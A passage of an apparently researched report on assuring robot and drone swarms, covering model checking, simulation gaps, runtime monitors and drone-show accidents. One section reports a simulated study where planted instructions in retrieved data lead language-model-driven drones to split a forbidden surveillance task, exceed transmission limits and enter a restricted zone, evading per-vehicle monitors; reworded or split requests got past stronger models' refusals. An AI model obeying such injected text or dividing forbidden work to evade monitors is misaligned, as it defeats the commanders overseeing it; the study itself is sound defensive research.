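The requirement held on every grid the team tried with two robots moving in step, but it failed with three. In one counterexample, two robots travel north together while the third goes south, loses contact after one step and turns round. It then follows the others north at the same speed and never catches up. The two in front are still in range of each other, so their rule does not make them turn back. Nembrini, who designed the algorithm, already knew of this flaw from other experiments and had corrected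 it in a later version. Dixon and colleagues also reproduced the failures in a simulator.

Some of their other counterexamples were misleading. When robots in the model moved one at a time, even two robots could lose each other, because one had to wait for its turn before it could react. Real robots check their contacts several times per step, so the team rejected these results and kept the model in which robots move together. A counterexample can reveal a fault in the model instead of the swarm, so a person who knows the robots has to decide which one is at fault.

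### Too many states, and how to count instead

Dixon and colleagues stopped at three robots because the number of states grows so fast. On a five-by-five grid, a robot can be in any of 25 squares, face any of four directions, and be either travelling normally or trying to rejoin the group. That makes 25 × 4 × 2 = 200 states. Each extra robot multiplies the total by 200:

| Robots | Joint states |
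|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 8,000,000 |
| 4 | 1,600,000,000 |
| 10 | about 10²³ |

In the model where robots move together, checking two robots took less than a second. Checking three took up to an hour on the smallest grid and longer on the next size up.

Konur, Dixon and Fisher, in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, avoid the problem by counting robots. If all the robots are identical, engineers often need to know only how many are doing each thing, not which ones. For a swarm that forages for food, they use a single diagram of five activities (searching, grabbing, depositing, heading home and resting) with a counter for each, instead of one copy of the model per robot. Engineers call this a macroscopic model. If 20 robots are searching and each has a 10% chance of finding food in the next step, the model moves two from the "searching" counter to the "grabbing"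 counter.

The cloakroom model has six activities, so 100 robots tracked individually would have 6¹⁰⁰ combinations of activities, a number with 78 digits. Counting only how many robots are in each activity reduces this to C(105, 5), or about 97 million. PRISM, the model checker that Konur and colleagues used, can analyse models with up to ten billion states. They checked swarms of 100 to 500 robots, and say that they could not have checked even tens of robots by combining individual models.

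Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) developed the idea in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, which uses counters to check a property for a swarm of any size. They tried the method on the alpha algorithm. Herd, Luck and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems*, instead use simulations to estimate statistically how likely a group behaviour is. Such an estimate lacks the guarantee that comes from checking every path.

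Counting robots does not record where they are. A model may show that four robots are searching, but not whether they are in front of the fire exit. Konur and colleagues also left out collision avoidance and rounded fractions of a robot to whole numbers. To check the cloakroom's exit, the Bristol team needed another source for the robots' positions.

### The cloakroom at four levels

In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) fed positions from simulations into the formal model, then compared the results with real robots. They call the approach corroborative because agreement between several methods should justify more confidence than any one method alone.

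In this small scenario, five robots have 200 seconds to find three carriers and bring them to a deposit area along one wall of a floor 3.7 metres square. The robots wander at random and steer round obstacles. A fire exit is in the opposite corner, and no robot may enter the red zone in front of it, which measures 0.85 by 1.85 metres. An amber zone half a metre wide surrounds the red zone and may hold at most one robot at a time.

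| Level | How it represents the cloakroom | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model | Six activities (searching, picking up, dropping off, and avoiding a collision during each), with labels for robots in the red or amber zone | Every path through the model |
| Low-fidelity simulation | Simple shapes; robots recognise every object correctly; carriers vanish on delivery | 1,000 |
| High-fidelity simulation | Friction, collisions and noise; the same control code as the real robots | 10 |
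| Real robots | Five DOTS laboratory robots, with separate cameras recording their positions | 5 |

The team used PRISM to check about 55 properties of the formal model. Some concern the probability that a robot enters a zone within a given time. Others compare how much the robots work and how much they dodge one another.

The fire-exit requirement failed at every level. In the model built from low-fidelity data, PRISM found a path that puts a robot in the red zone at timestep 11 of 200. The real robots spent longer in the forbidden areas than the high-fidelity simulation had predicted:

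| Average time per 200-second run | High-fidelity simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

The low-fidelity simulation understated the problem even more. The formal model built from its data has a robot in the red zone in 14 of 200 states, compared with 46 of 200 in the model built from the high-fidelity data. If each state stands for about a second, which is how often the team sampled the data, a robot was at the exit for 7% of the time in the simple simulator, 23% in the detailed one and 37% in the laboratory. The swarm broke the rule at all three levels, but the breach was larger at each more realistic level. If the rule had allowed a robot at the exit for up to a quarter of the time, the swarm would have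 met it in both simulations and still broken it in the laboratory.

PRISM also found two problems in the low-fidelity data. The swarm broke the 10% limit on stationary robots, and it spent more time avoiding collisions than doing its job. In the worst case, the robots could livelock, dodging one another forever without delivering anything. Abeywickrama and colleagues did not check either problem on the real robots, so the agreement across levels applies only to the fire exit.

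Comparing levels also exposed a mistake in the model. In the first version of the low-fidelity simulator, a robot that had picked up a carrier went back to searching without a separate stage for dropping it off. The verification engineers noticed the omission, and the designers added the stage.

### How much the agreement is worth

The fire exit was an easy test, because nothing in the robots' rules keeps them away from it. The red zone covers about 11% of the floor. If five robots were spread evenly at random, at least one would be in it about 46% of the time, or 91 seconds in 200. The real figure of 73 seconds is not far below that, even though the robots start on the other side of the room. The study describes its requirements as being about emergent behaviour that engineers could not predict from the robots' controllers, but a single robot wandering at random would also reach the exit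 eventually. Crowding in the amber zone and the time lost to avoidance are better examples of emergence.

The four levels are also not fully independent. The formal model takes its numbers from the simulators, so PRISM can calculate what those numbers imply but cannot show that they are wrong. Only tests on the real robots could have shown that the simulators were inaccurate. Before building the model, the team also averaged the simulation runs and sorted the activity probabilities into five bands. PRISM checks this averaged model exhaustively, but the averaging could have hidden a rare bad run among the 1,000.

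That evidence is thin. Five runs of 200 seconds come to less than 17 minutes, and the study gives averages without saying how much the runs varied. The cameras had robots' positions for only 79% to 90% of the recorded time, because they lost sight of robots that were, for example, underneath a carrier. The longest gap for one robot was 22.8 seconds, more than twice as long as a robot must stay still to count as stationary. These limits matter little for showing that the swarm breaks a rule, because it did so often and in view of the cameras, but engineers would need far more data with fewer gaps to show that a swarm keeps a rule.

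How much more testing is needed depends on the rule. If accidents happen at a constant average rate and none occurs during a test, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three divided by the length of the test. To show with that confidence that the swarm has fewer than one hard collision a day, they would need about 72 hours of operation without any. The 1,000 low-fidelity runs simulate about 56 hours in total.

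Abeywickrama and colleagues propose several repairs: a Bluetooth beacon that marks the exit so that robots can avoid it, rules that spread the robots out, and random time limits on avoidance. They had not yet tested these. The study shows that the approach can find a fault with little effort before any guest is in the room. It does not yet include a swarm that passed. A pass would be harder to trust than a failure, because one counterexample refutes a safety claim, whereas a proof of safety depends on how accurate its model is.

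### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in use. The cloakroom figures give a rough measure of it for one swarm. The high-fidelity simulator and the real robots ran the same code, so the extra 27 seconds in the red zone must come from the simulator's physics, details of the set-up or chance. Abeywickrama and colleagues point to the robots' random movements and to small inaccuracies that add up over a run. They expect the difference to shrink with more trials, but say that running enough physical trials to find out would cost too much. The two simulators are harder to compare because their robots used different code for wandering, avoiding collisions and working out where they were.

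*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the reality gap as a major obstacle for the whole field. The report comes from a workshop in June 2024, where 30 participants compared 11 case studies. In one, a robotic arm for catching space debris seemed to meet its requirements in simulation, but tests on a physical arm revealed limits that the simulation had missed.

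Farrell and colleagues add that "real-world" systems rarely face the open world either. Most work within tight limits, such as a closed factory or warehouse, and the workshop thought this was often the right engineering choice. On this view, engineers should ask which parts of reality a test includes and which it leaves out. The Bristol laboratory trial included real wheels, sensors and radio traffic, but not guests, a full-sized hall or an evening's work.

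The workshop also found no agreed way to combine evidence from proofs, simulations and physical tests, or to be sure that different methods are checking the same property. In the cloakroom, all the levels used the same red zone, so they did check the same property. But there is no formula for weighing 1,000 runs in a simple simulator against five with physical robots. A reasonable approach is to rely on the robot runs for how often something happens, and to use the simulators to look for situations that five runs would miss.

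Control software that works on one kind of robot may also fail on another. *Towards applied swarm robotics* (2025), by researchers at the Université libre de Bruxelles, describes this as part of a wider "deployment gap". A pattern of random wandering tuned for Kilobots, for example, performed poorly on e-pucks. The cloakroom results therefore hold for DOTS robots, and a company that built the swarm from other machines would have to repeat the tests. The article also describes an easy way to get an early warning, which is to run the software in a second simulator that differs from the one used in design. Software that fails there is less likely to work on real robots.

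*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports a similar experience with robots that check for collisions as they move. Earlier work had validated the method only in simulation. The method performed well in field experiments, but its effectiveness depended heavily on the robots' hardware, and the team needed extensive real-world data to deploy it safely. Cyber agents also have a reality gap, between test networks and the networks people use.

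### From an indoor floor to outdoor and military swarms

Abeywickrama and colleagues say that AERoS suits any kind of swarm, on the ground or in the air. That is plausible for the six stages. A team building search drones could also set limits for the group, decide in advance what its tests must cover, and use counters to check how many drones are searching at once, but it could not reuse the cloakroom's numbers.

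The cloakroom's operating domain is dry and smooth, with no step higher than half a centimetre, and most outdoor sites break at least one of those conditions. The cloakroom's five robots share less than 14 square metres and keep getting in each other's way, whereas the Brussels researchers expect many real swarms to be sparse and to need different control strategies. A sparse swarm might rarely suffer from livelock but often lose radio contact, which the cloakroom study did not test. The safe response to trouble also depends on the type of robot. AERoS requires that people can shut down the whole swarm in an emergency during the final tests. A wheeled robot that loses power stops, which is usually safe unless it is in front of an exit, but a drone falls.

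Results from a small swarm also may not hold for a bigger one, even indoors. The trial used five robots for an application meant to serve up to 10,000 people, and the e-puck experiments showed that adding robots can make a group less reliable.

Military use adds an opponent. The probabilities in the cloakroom study describe robots that wander at random in a room where nobody is trying to mislead them. If an enemy can jam the radio or plant a false beacon, a failure that happens once in a thousand random runs may happen every time the enemy wants it to. Model checking can help in principle, because engineers can include the opponent's moves in the model and check whether any sequence of them leads to harm. But they have to think of the moves first, and every move they add increases the number of states. Abeywickrama and colleagues name changing and possibly hostile environments as a key challenge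 for their next goal, generating swarm rules that come with a proof.

Researchers have begun to design assurance methods for that setting. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) proposes one for surveillance swarms that use language models in contested areas. The paper leaves larger physical trials for future work, along with a formal argument that its way of combining evidence is sound.

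## Experiments with monitors that keep a swarm within limits

Proofs, simulations and laboratory trials end before a swarm starts work. Runtime assurance continues the checking while the swarm is in use, through a simple monitor that can override a complex controller. This approach lets engineers use software that performs well even though they cannot fully verify it.

A runtime assurance system saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 went into a dive. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the aircraft's collision avoidance system predicted that the jet would hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The complex controller in this case was a person, but it could equally be a neural network, because the monitor only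 has to predict where the aircraft is heading, not model how the controller makes its decisions.

### How a simple system overrides a complex one

Runtime assurance repeats the same few steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as flying north at 10 metres per second.
2. A monitor measures the drone's state and predicts where the command would take it in the next moment.
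3. If the predicted state is safe, a switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the switch sends a command from a simple backup controller, for example to brake and hover.
5. Once the drone is well inside the limit again, the switch can hand control back. Engineers set this second threshold further in than the first, so that control does not flicker between the two controllers.

Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. According to *ASTM F3269* by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, Seto and colleagues proposed it in 1998, and Sha used it for aerospace in 2001, describing it as using "simplicity to control complexity".

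The standards body ASTM International built its aircraft standard F3269 around the same idea. The first edition, from 2017, was for drones. The current one, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. It offers an alternative to the usual approval process, which requires manufacturers to provide evidence about the design of all the hardware and software on board.

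According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the second edition, the alternative requires the monitor, the switch and the backup to all reach the level of assurance that the complex controller would otherwise have needed. Every condition in which the complex controller operates also needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the aircraft must not operate in that condition. For example, a drone whose only backup is to land on the spot should not fly over a lake.

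This design lets engineers change the complex controller without verifying the safety system again. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller. If it keeps producing unsafe commands, the drone may stay safe but brake for the whole flight.

### Calculating a safe distance

Suppose two drones fly straight at each other at 10 m/s each. Each takes 0.2 seconds to react and can then brake at 5 m/s². A drone covers 10 × 0.2 = 2 metres while reacting and another 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres while braking. Each drone therefore needs 12 metres to stop, so the monitors must act while the drones are still at least 24 metres apart.

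If the monitors wait until the gap is 15 metres, the drones have not yet touched, but they can no longer brake in time and will collide at a combined speed of about 13 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between states that obey a rule now and states from which the system can go on obeying it. In their example, two aircraft must stay 30 metres apart. A wingman slightly more than 30 metres from the leader is obeying the rule, but may be flying too fast to avoid breaking it. A monitor has to keep the aircraft within the smaller group of states from which they can go on obeying the rule.

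Engineers can write this as a control barrier function, which measures how much room is left and limits how fast it may shrink. For two drones:

dh/dt ≥ −αh, where h = d − D − vτ − v²/(4a)

- h is the spare distance, and dh/dt is how fast it changes.
- d is the distance between the drones, and D is the smallest distance allowed.
- v is the speed at which the gap is closing, or zero if the drones are moving apart.
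- τ (tau) is the reaction time.
- a is the braking that each drone can manage.
- α (alpha) is a positive number that the engineer chooses. It sets how quickly the drones may use up the spare distance.

With the numbers above and D set to zero, h reaches zero at 24 metres. A barrier function slows the drones earlier and more gently than a plain Simplex switch, which does nothing until h is almost zero and then brakes hard. If α is 1 per second, the spare distance may shrink at up to 10 m/s when 10 metres are left, but only at up to 1 m/s when one metre is left.

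The calculation works because physics limits what a drone can do between two sensor readings. A computer network has no equivalent distance. The result is accurate only if the inputs are. If a heavy load halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the drones need 44 metres. If they fly twice as fast with their original brakes, they need 88 metres.

The formula also holds only if both drones brake. If only one does, it stops after 2.2 seconds, but the other has flown 22 metres in that time and is still approaching. The first drone's fallback then has to be moving aside instead of braking. A safe distance in a swarm therefore depends on the neighbours' fallbacks as well as the drone's own. The rule must also hold for every pair of drones, and there are 45 pairs among ten drones and 4,950 among 100. Each drone only needs to check the ones near it, but in a dense group there may be no single command that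 keeps it clear of them all.

### Fences, batteries and lost links

Monitors can enforce other limits in the same way, such as a geofence, which is a boundary on the map that a drone must not cross. At 10 m/s, the drone in the example has to start braking 12 metres before the boundary. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center study of low-flying cargo drones in which the safety system ends the flight if a drone crosses the geofence, so that the aircraft cannot reach a populated area. This drastic fallback is acceptable because the route runs over unpopulated land.

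| Limit | What the monitor measures | Common fallback | When the fallback can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to another drone | Gap and closing speed | Brake or move aside | The other drone does not brake, or a third is in the way |
| Geofence | Position and speed | Turn back, land or end the flight | The position signal is false, or there are people below |
| Energy | Charge left and distance home | Return or land | The wind is stronger than expected |
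| Radio link | Time since the last message | Hover, return or land | An opponent is jamming the link on purpose |

A drone's energy limit should change during the flight, depending on how long it would take to get home. Suppose a drone uses 4% of its battery a minute and keeps 10% in reserve. It must turn back at 22% when it is three minutes from home, and at 34% when it is six minutes away. Hovering is a reasonable response to an obstacle but not to a low battery, because hovering continues to drain it.

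Fallbacks can also conflict within one aircraft. A collision monitor may call for a swerve that would take the drone across its geofence. F3269 requires the designer to set clear priorities between monitors but does not specify what they should be. Nagarajan and colleagues list the problem as a topic for further research.

### When every drone falls back at once

In July 2023, after a technical fault, as many as 440 of the 500 drones in a Melbourne light show attempted emergency landings in the Yarra River. Almost 350 were lost, according to *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a paper from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi, which relies on press coverage for the case. Nobody was hurt. An emergency landing makes sense for one faulty drone above a field, but not for hundreds of drones together above water.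 The case shows how a shared fallback can turn one fault into the loss of most of a fleet.

Returning home can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose 100 drones lose their radio link at the same time and share a landing pad that can take one every 20 seconds. The last would land after 33 minutes. If each drone has a five-minute reserve, only 15 land safely, even though every drone's own monitor correctly calculated that it had enough charge to get home. The designer has to plan the fallback for the group, for example with several landing sites and a larger reserve for drones that will have to queue. TII's *A Testing Framework for E2E Zero Trust, Secure, Resilient, and Safe Autonomous Systems* describes drones that can land or return home on their own if they lose satellite positioning or their battery fails. It also describes tests of how the whole fleet responds to such failures.

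The two drones in the stopping example must detect each other at 24 metres or more. If their own sensors reach only 10 metres, they have to rely on positions sent by radio, which may be late or false. TII's *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety* warns that one drone's mistaken reading can cascade through a swarm. TII wants the other drones to check such a reading against their own and discount it if it does not fit, which works only if another drone can observe the same thing.

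TII proposes monitors at three levels: on each drone, on a more capable drone that oversees a group, and at a ground station with the final say. Each drone reports the most serious problems directly to the ground station. TII's example is a cyber-attack on the swarm's whole control system. Such an attack could also cut the link to the ground, so each drone would still need its own safe fallback. TII also uses machine learning in its monitors to spot unusual behaviour. This may catch faults that nobody listed, but it loses part of the advantage of Simplex, because a learned monitor is much harder to verify than a simple rule.

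### Limits that apply only to the group

A swarm may break a rule even if every drone keeps within its own limits. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with a simulated reconnaissance mission, described in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*. Three drones and a ground vehicle watch two sectors, and a language model on each machine turns the commander's order into tasks. The order forbids them to compile a complete profile of a certain facility without approval.

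An opponent plants a note in the data that the drones retrieve, with instructions to divide the work on the facility among themselves. One drone records coordinates, another takes images, a third identifies communications equipment and the fourth maps access routes. Each task is permitted by itself, but together they make up the forbidden profile. The drones also exceed a limit on the group's total radio transmissions, and one enters a restricted zone without authorisation.

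A mission monitor that combined reports from all the vehicles detected these three violations, but the monitors on individual vehicles detected none of them. Kekatos and colleagues then deleted one report in one run and completely jammed one vehicle in another.

| Monitoring | All reports arrive | One report lost | One vehicle jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On each vehicle only | 0 of 3 found | 0 of 3 found | 0 of 3 found |
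| Mission monitor with ordinary messaging | 3 found | 2 found, 1 wrongly cleared | 1 found, 2 wrongly cleared |
| Mission monitor that tracks missing reports | 3 found | 2 found, 1 marked "unknown" | 1 found, 2 marked "unknown" |

The ordinary mission monitor counted missing evidence as compliance. It cleared three real violations across the campaign, while the version that tracks missing reports cleared none. The individual monitors missed nine, if group violations they could not detect are counted as cleared. The tracking version numbers every report, so a gap in the numbers reveals a loss. It also runs a clock away from the vehicles to detect when a vehicle has gone silent. Without the numbering, this monitor wrongly cleared one violation after a lost report, and without the clock, it wrongly cleared two under jamming.

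The engineer has to decide how long a silence must last before it triggers a warning. With a two-second limit, ordinary radio interruptions set off about three false warnings per mission. A ten-second limit produced none, but the monitor took about nine seconds to detect jamming, during which a drone at 10 m/s flies 90 metres. Five seconds was a reasonable compromise.

False reports are harder to handle than missing ones. In one test, the vehicles understated their transmissions, so the total appeared to be 800 bytes, below the limit of 900. A separate radio receiver measured the true total of 1,200 bytes. Without an independent sensor, the monitor would have accepted the false total.

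All these results come from simulation. One version used flight-control software with simulated aircraft physics and gave the same verdicts. The perfect scores largely follow from the design, because a monitor that has the rule and receives all the reports must detect the violation. The attack was less artificial, as Kekatos and colleagues had real language models produce the split. In a separate study with seven models, weaker open models complied with the planted instructions. The strongest hosted models refused the request when it was stated openly but complied when it was reworded or divided into harmless-looking pieces.

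The mission monitor also falls short of full runtime assurance because it reports a violation but does not prevent it. It reports the forbidden profile when a vehicle collects the last piece, and a commander must then decide what to do about a collection that nobody can undo. A drone's collision monitor, by contrast, acts while there is still room to stop. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a preventive monitor for cars, which checks each high-level command in advance to see whether the car could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A swarm could do something similar by refusing the last collection task, as long as the reports of the earlier ones had arrived.

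### When the monitor itself comes under attack

A software monitor often shares a computer with the software it oversees, so an intruder who takes over one may reach the other. A group at universities in Munich, Rome and Molise raises this objection to Simplex and to drone practice under F3269. The group proposes putting the last safeguard in analogue circuits, which have no program for an intruder to change. Its January 2026 paper, *Guarded Swarms*, presents a design for circuits that can block an unsafe command within microseconds, but leaves testing for later.

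In *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026), each vehicle carries a board between its controller and its motors. The board has limits on thrust and tilt, proximity sensors, cut-outs for current and heat, an emergency stop, and a receiver that makes the vehicle land or shut down if a radio tone disappears. The circuits work in parallel, and any one of them can intervene. If none does, the command reaches the motors unchanged.

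The first tests came in November. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, simulated two drones and a ground vehicle guarding a stretch of coast against an intruding drone. They ran real autopilot code, but they simulated the analogue board in software, on the same computer as everything else. They attacked the system in several ways and ran each set-up ten times.

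| Attack | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A forged mission sends a drone towards a building | Veto applied by the drone's control program or by a separate gate | No collisions; the drone stops about 6 metres away |
| An intruder takes over the control program and ignores the veto | Veto applied by that same program | 10 collisions in 10 runs, at about 5 m/s |
| The same attack | Veto applied by a separate gate | No collisions; the drone stops about 6 metres away |
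| Someone holds the monitor's clock at zero | Whole system | The vehicle stays grounded in all 10 runs |
| Someone freezes the clock at a plausible time, and the sensors stop | Monitor tested alone | The monitor goes on trusting old readings in all 10 runs |

The runs in the second and third rows used the same monitor and limits, and differed only in whether the compromised program could ignore the monitor's verdict. The test therefore strongly supports the design rule that the switch must be outside anything an intruder might control. It is weaker evidence of how often the system would fail, since ten runs without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate of up to 28%.

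The runs also illustrate the stopping calculation. By default, the board intervened 1.5 metres from an obstacle, but a drone flying at 5 m/s took about 4 metres to stop. The team therefore set the drones' limit at 10 metres and had the board release its veto only beyond 12 metres.

Another collision was accidental. An early version of the software kept reassigning the intruder to the nearest drone, so both drones ended up chasing it and hit each other. Their monitors were working, but each had only a single forward-facing beam, and the drones approached from above and below. A rule about the distance between drones therefore needs sensors that cover every direction. The tilt guard triggered after the impact, but an order to hold position could not right an overturned drone.

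### What the hardware costs

An analogue board can enforce only what it can measure on its own vehicle. It can detect a nearby wall, but not whether a human approved the mission or whether four drones are together compiling a forbidden profile. In another of the November tests, the team fed the system forged observations of a nonexistent intruder. The software confirmed the threat in all ten runs, and launched an interception in all ten when the simulated supervisor authorised it. Only a refusal prevented the launch. The board could not have stopped the drones from launching, though it could have kept them from hitting something on the way.

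Safeguards that always stop a vehicle when they fail also give an opponent a way to stop the swarm. The clock attack, for example, grounded a healthy vehicle. Borghoff and colleagues point out that the analogue circuits need no clock, so real hardware would remove that weakness. The radio tone creates another weakness, because anyone who can jam it could make every drone in range land or shut down. A shutdown might be acceptable over an empty beach but not over a crowd.

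False alarms add up as well. Suppose a board has six circuits, and each triggers wrongly on one flight in a thousand. A single drone's board then intervenes unnecessarily on about 0.6% of flights. In a swarm of 100 drones, this happens to at least one drone on 45% of flights, if the errors are independent. The other drones must then adjust to a neighbour that suddenly slows down or lands. Borghoff and colleagues expect the coordination software to tolerate small deviations. *Guarded Swarms* promises safety only for the individual vehicle, and coordination only as good as conditions allow.

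In July, the group also proposed moving some of the coordination rules into programmable chips (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026, *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*). The chip would check that evidence is recent and that a human has given approval before a mission can start. It would handle only short labels, such as a topic, a time and a confidence level, and leave interpretation to software, so it would still accept a false label from a compromised program. The group has not built a prototype and does not yet know how to keep the chip's guarantees when drones join, leave or fail during a mission, which may happen on every flight of a large swarm.

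## What swarms have done in field trials and in service

Engineers have tried most of these monitors only in simulation. Fleets in service rely more on simpler protections, such as flying over water, keeping the public away and having a person approve each attack. Many of these fleets are not swarms in the sense used here, because the machines do not coordinate with each other.

| Fielded group | Who decides what each machine does | Is it a swarm? |
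|---|---|---|
| Light-show fleet | Designers fix every path before take-off | No, although operators and accident investigators call it one |
| Operator-supervised military group | A person assigns or approves tasks, and software does the flying | Only if the machines also coordinate among themselves |
| Group that redistributes tasks | Software gives one machine's work to another that is better placed | Yes, if the machines settle this among themselves; no, if one central program allocates all the work |

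A group can redistribute tasks and still have a human supervisor, so some military systems fit two of these descriptions.

Drone light shows are the best documented publicly, because civil investigators examine their accidents and publish the findings. The drones in a show do not react to one another, so these findings contain no evidence about emergent behaviour. But they do cover two hazards that also apply to swarms, which are that a wrong setting can reach every machine and that hundreds of machines can need a fallback at the same moment.

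### Orlando: a wrong centre point

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements set out 500 drones for a holiday show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Soon after take-off, some of them collided and fell. One flew towards the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

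The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes the evening, and the radio station WDBO, in *NTSB* (2026), summarised the board's final findings in September 2026. The weather played no obvious part, since the sky was clear and the wind was only 6 knots. The errors built up as follows:

1. Twelve days before the show, Sky Elements reduced the standard buffer of its geofence from 5 metres to 1 metre. The pilot did not update the laptop, which kept the old setting.
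2. The pilot placed the centre of the show about 5 metres away from its proper position over the launch site. As a result, the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths.
3. The heading was also wrong, by about 7 degrees. This moved the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators.
4. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones.
5. About five drones would not accept their launch data. The crew fixed the network, restarted the whole fleet and withdrew two drones that still did not report ready.
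6. The crew launched without sending the file that contained the final flight paths.
7. The drones took off in uneven layers, crossed one another's paths and collided.

Sky Elements recovered about 42 of the affected drones and the police recovered one. Another five probably fell into the lake. That makes about 48, or a tenth of those that took off.

The fault was in the settings for the whole show rather than in any one drone. The crew had checked the drones, confirmed that the software matched on all the show computers, and waited for the remaining systems to show green. In the terms used earlier, these checks verified that the equipment was ready to fly but did not validate the plan, because they did not cover whether the plan fitted the site. The NTSB found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to verify the critical settings.

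A safeguard can fail along with the system it protects if both depend on the same setting. The geofence should have protected the audience even if the flight paths were wrong, but the wrong heading that moved the show also brought the fence too close to the crowd. The outdated buffer then let drones stray a further 4 metres.

The pilot could have stopped the show but decided that would be more dangerous, because pausing took several steps and the crew would then have had to bring hundreds of drones down from mid-air. The pilot watched the remaining drones, which finished the show without further trouble. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later suspended the waiver that allowed Sky Elements to fly shows near crowds and at night, as DroneDJ (2025) reported. Sky Elements has since allowed more time for setting up, expanded pilot training and required the chief pilot or a second-in-command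 to verify the settings before launch.

### Melbourne: wind that every drone met at once

The drones that fell into the water at the Melbourne show in July 2023 also had a shared cause of failure. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's official investigation, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), found that the main cause was wind, rather than the technical fault reported in the press. It also found that 427 of the 500 drones were lost, more than the press had reported.

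Each drone flew its own list of timed waypoints, as little as 1.5 metres from the next drone. None had sensors for avoiding collisions, so the fleet was safe only while every drone was in the right place at the right time. The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 metres per second. In the 40 minutes before launch, the crew's readings were mostly between 5.5 and 7 metres per second, with one brief gust of 15. The pilot pointed out that the crew had taken them all at ground level. The copilot, who was also the company's chief pilot, thought conditions were suitable, and the crew launched the drones.

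The company was under pressure to fly. The harbour authority had closed the water for only 15 minutes and refused to move the closure to a calmer time. The client wanted to know whether the show would go on, and the company's new chief executive had come to watch.

Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, 45 drones were out of position. The fleet then moved out over the harbour, where the wind was more than twice the limit, and within 30 seconds over half the drones were reporting errors. The pilot's first order to hold position failed because the pilot had not selected any drones. The second got through, but the drones could not hold position in that wind. The ground station then lost contact with almost 400 of them in 20 seconds.

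The other fallbacks were no better suited. Sending the whole fleet back to the launch site would probably have caused collisions, because the drones could not detect one another. A drone that crossed the geofence would try to return, and if it stayed outside, its motors would shut down. The copilot manually triggered a similar cut-off on one drone that was flying away. Both cut-offs keep a stray drone from travelling far, but they make it fall.

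The wind speed had been on the pilot's screen throughout the flight. A software update had added the display without an alarm, and neither pilot knew it was there. The pilot told investigators that they would probably have ended the show if they had seen the reading. The company now sends up single drones to measure the wind before a show and has added several points at which the crew must decide whether to continue.

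### What kept people safe at the shows

In Melbourne 427 drones fell, and in Orlando 48, but the only injury was in Orlando, because the drones there fell near a crowd while those in Melbourne fell over a closed harbour. Invented figures can illustrate the effect. If a falling drone had one chance in 10,000 of hitting somebody over the harbour and one in 50 near the crowd, the 427 falls would have about a 4% chance of hurting anyone, while the 48 falls would hurt about one person on average.

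Under Australian rules, nobody may fly more than one drone at a time without specific approval. The Melbourne company's approval named its pilots, limited each drone to 750 grams, and required a notice to other aircraft, a fallback for a lost radio link, and an exclusion zone. Police and other boats kept vessels out of the harbour.

Even so, the margin was smaller than it should have been. The pilot had raised the show to a maximum of 126 metres to clear a boat's mast, exceeding the approved 120. The company's own table required a 70-metre exclusion zone at about that height, but a public jetty was only 62 metres from the edge of the show. After the pilot had added the geofence buffer, between 47 and 54 metres remained. The ATSB calculated that winds of twice the limit would have required more than 100 metres. The crew's boundary was too small for the conditions that night, so luck also helped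 to prevent injuries.

Other shows have also lost many drones. FLYING's *Questions Remain After July Fourth Drone Show Falls Apart* reports that 55 of 200 drones fell during a Fourth of July show at SeaTac, near Seattle. In May 2026, a show at Sydney Harbour lost 89 drones, and the ATSB opened another investigation.

| Show | Drones lost | What went wrong | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne, July 2023 | 427 of 500 | Wind above the limit | None |
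| Orlando, December 2024 | About 48 of 498 | Wrong settings for the whole show | One child, seriously |
| SeaTac, a Fourth of July | 55 of 200 | Drones malfunctioned and did not make their programmed return | None reported |
| Sydney, May 2026 | 89 | Subject of an ATSB investigation | None |

These look like common-cause failures. If each of the 200 drones at SeaTac had an independent 1% chance of failing, the show would lose two on average, and losing 55 would be practically impossible. The Melbourne pilot had never seen more than one autopilot failure at a time, but that night there were up to ten.

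### Military trials and combat

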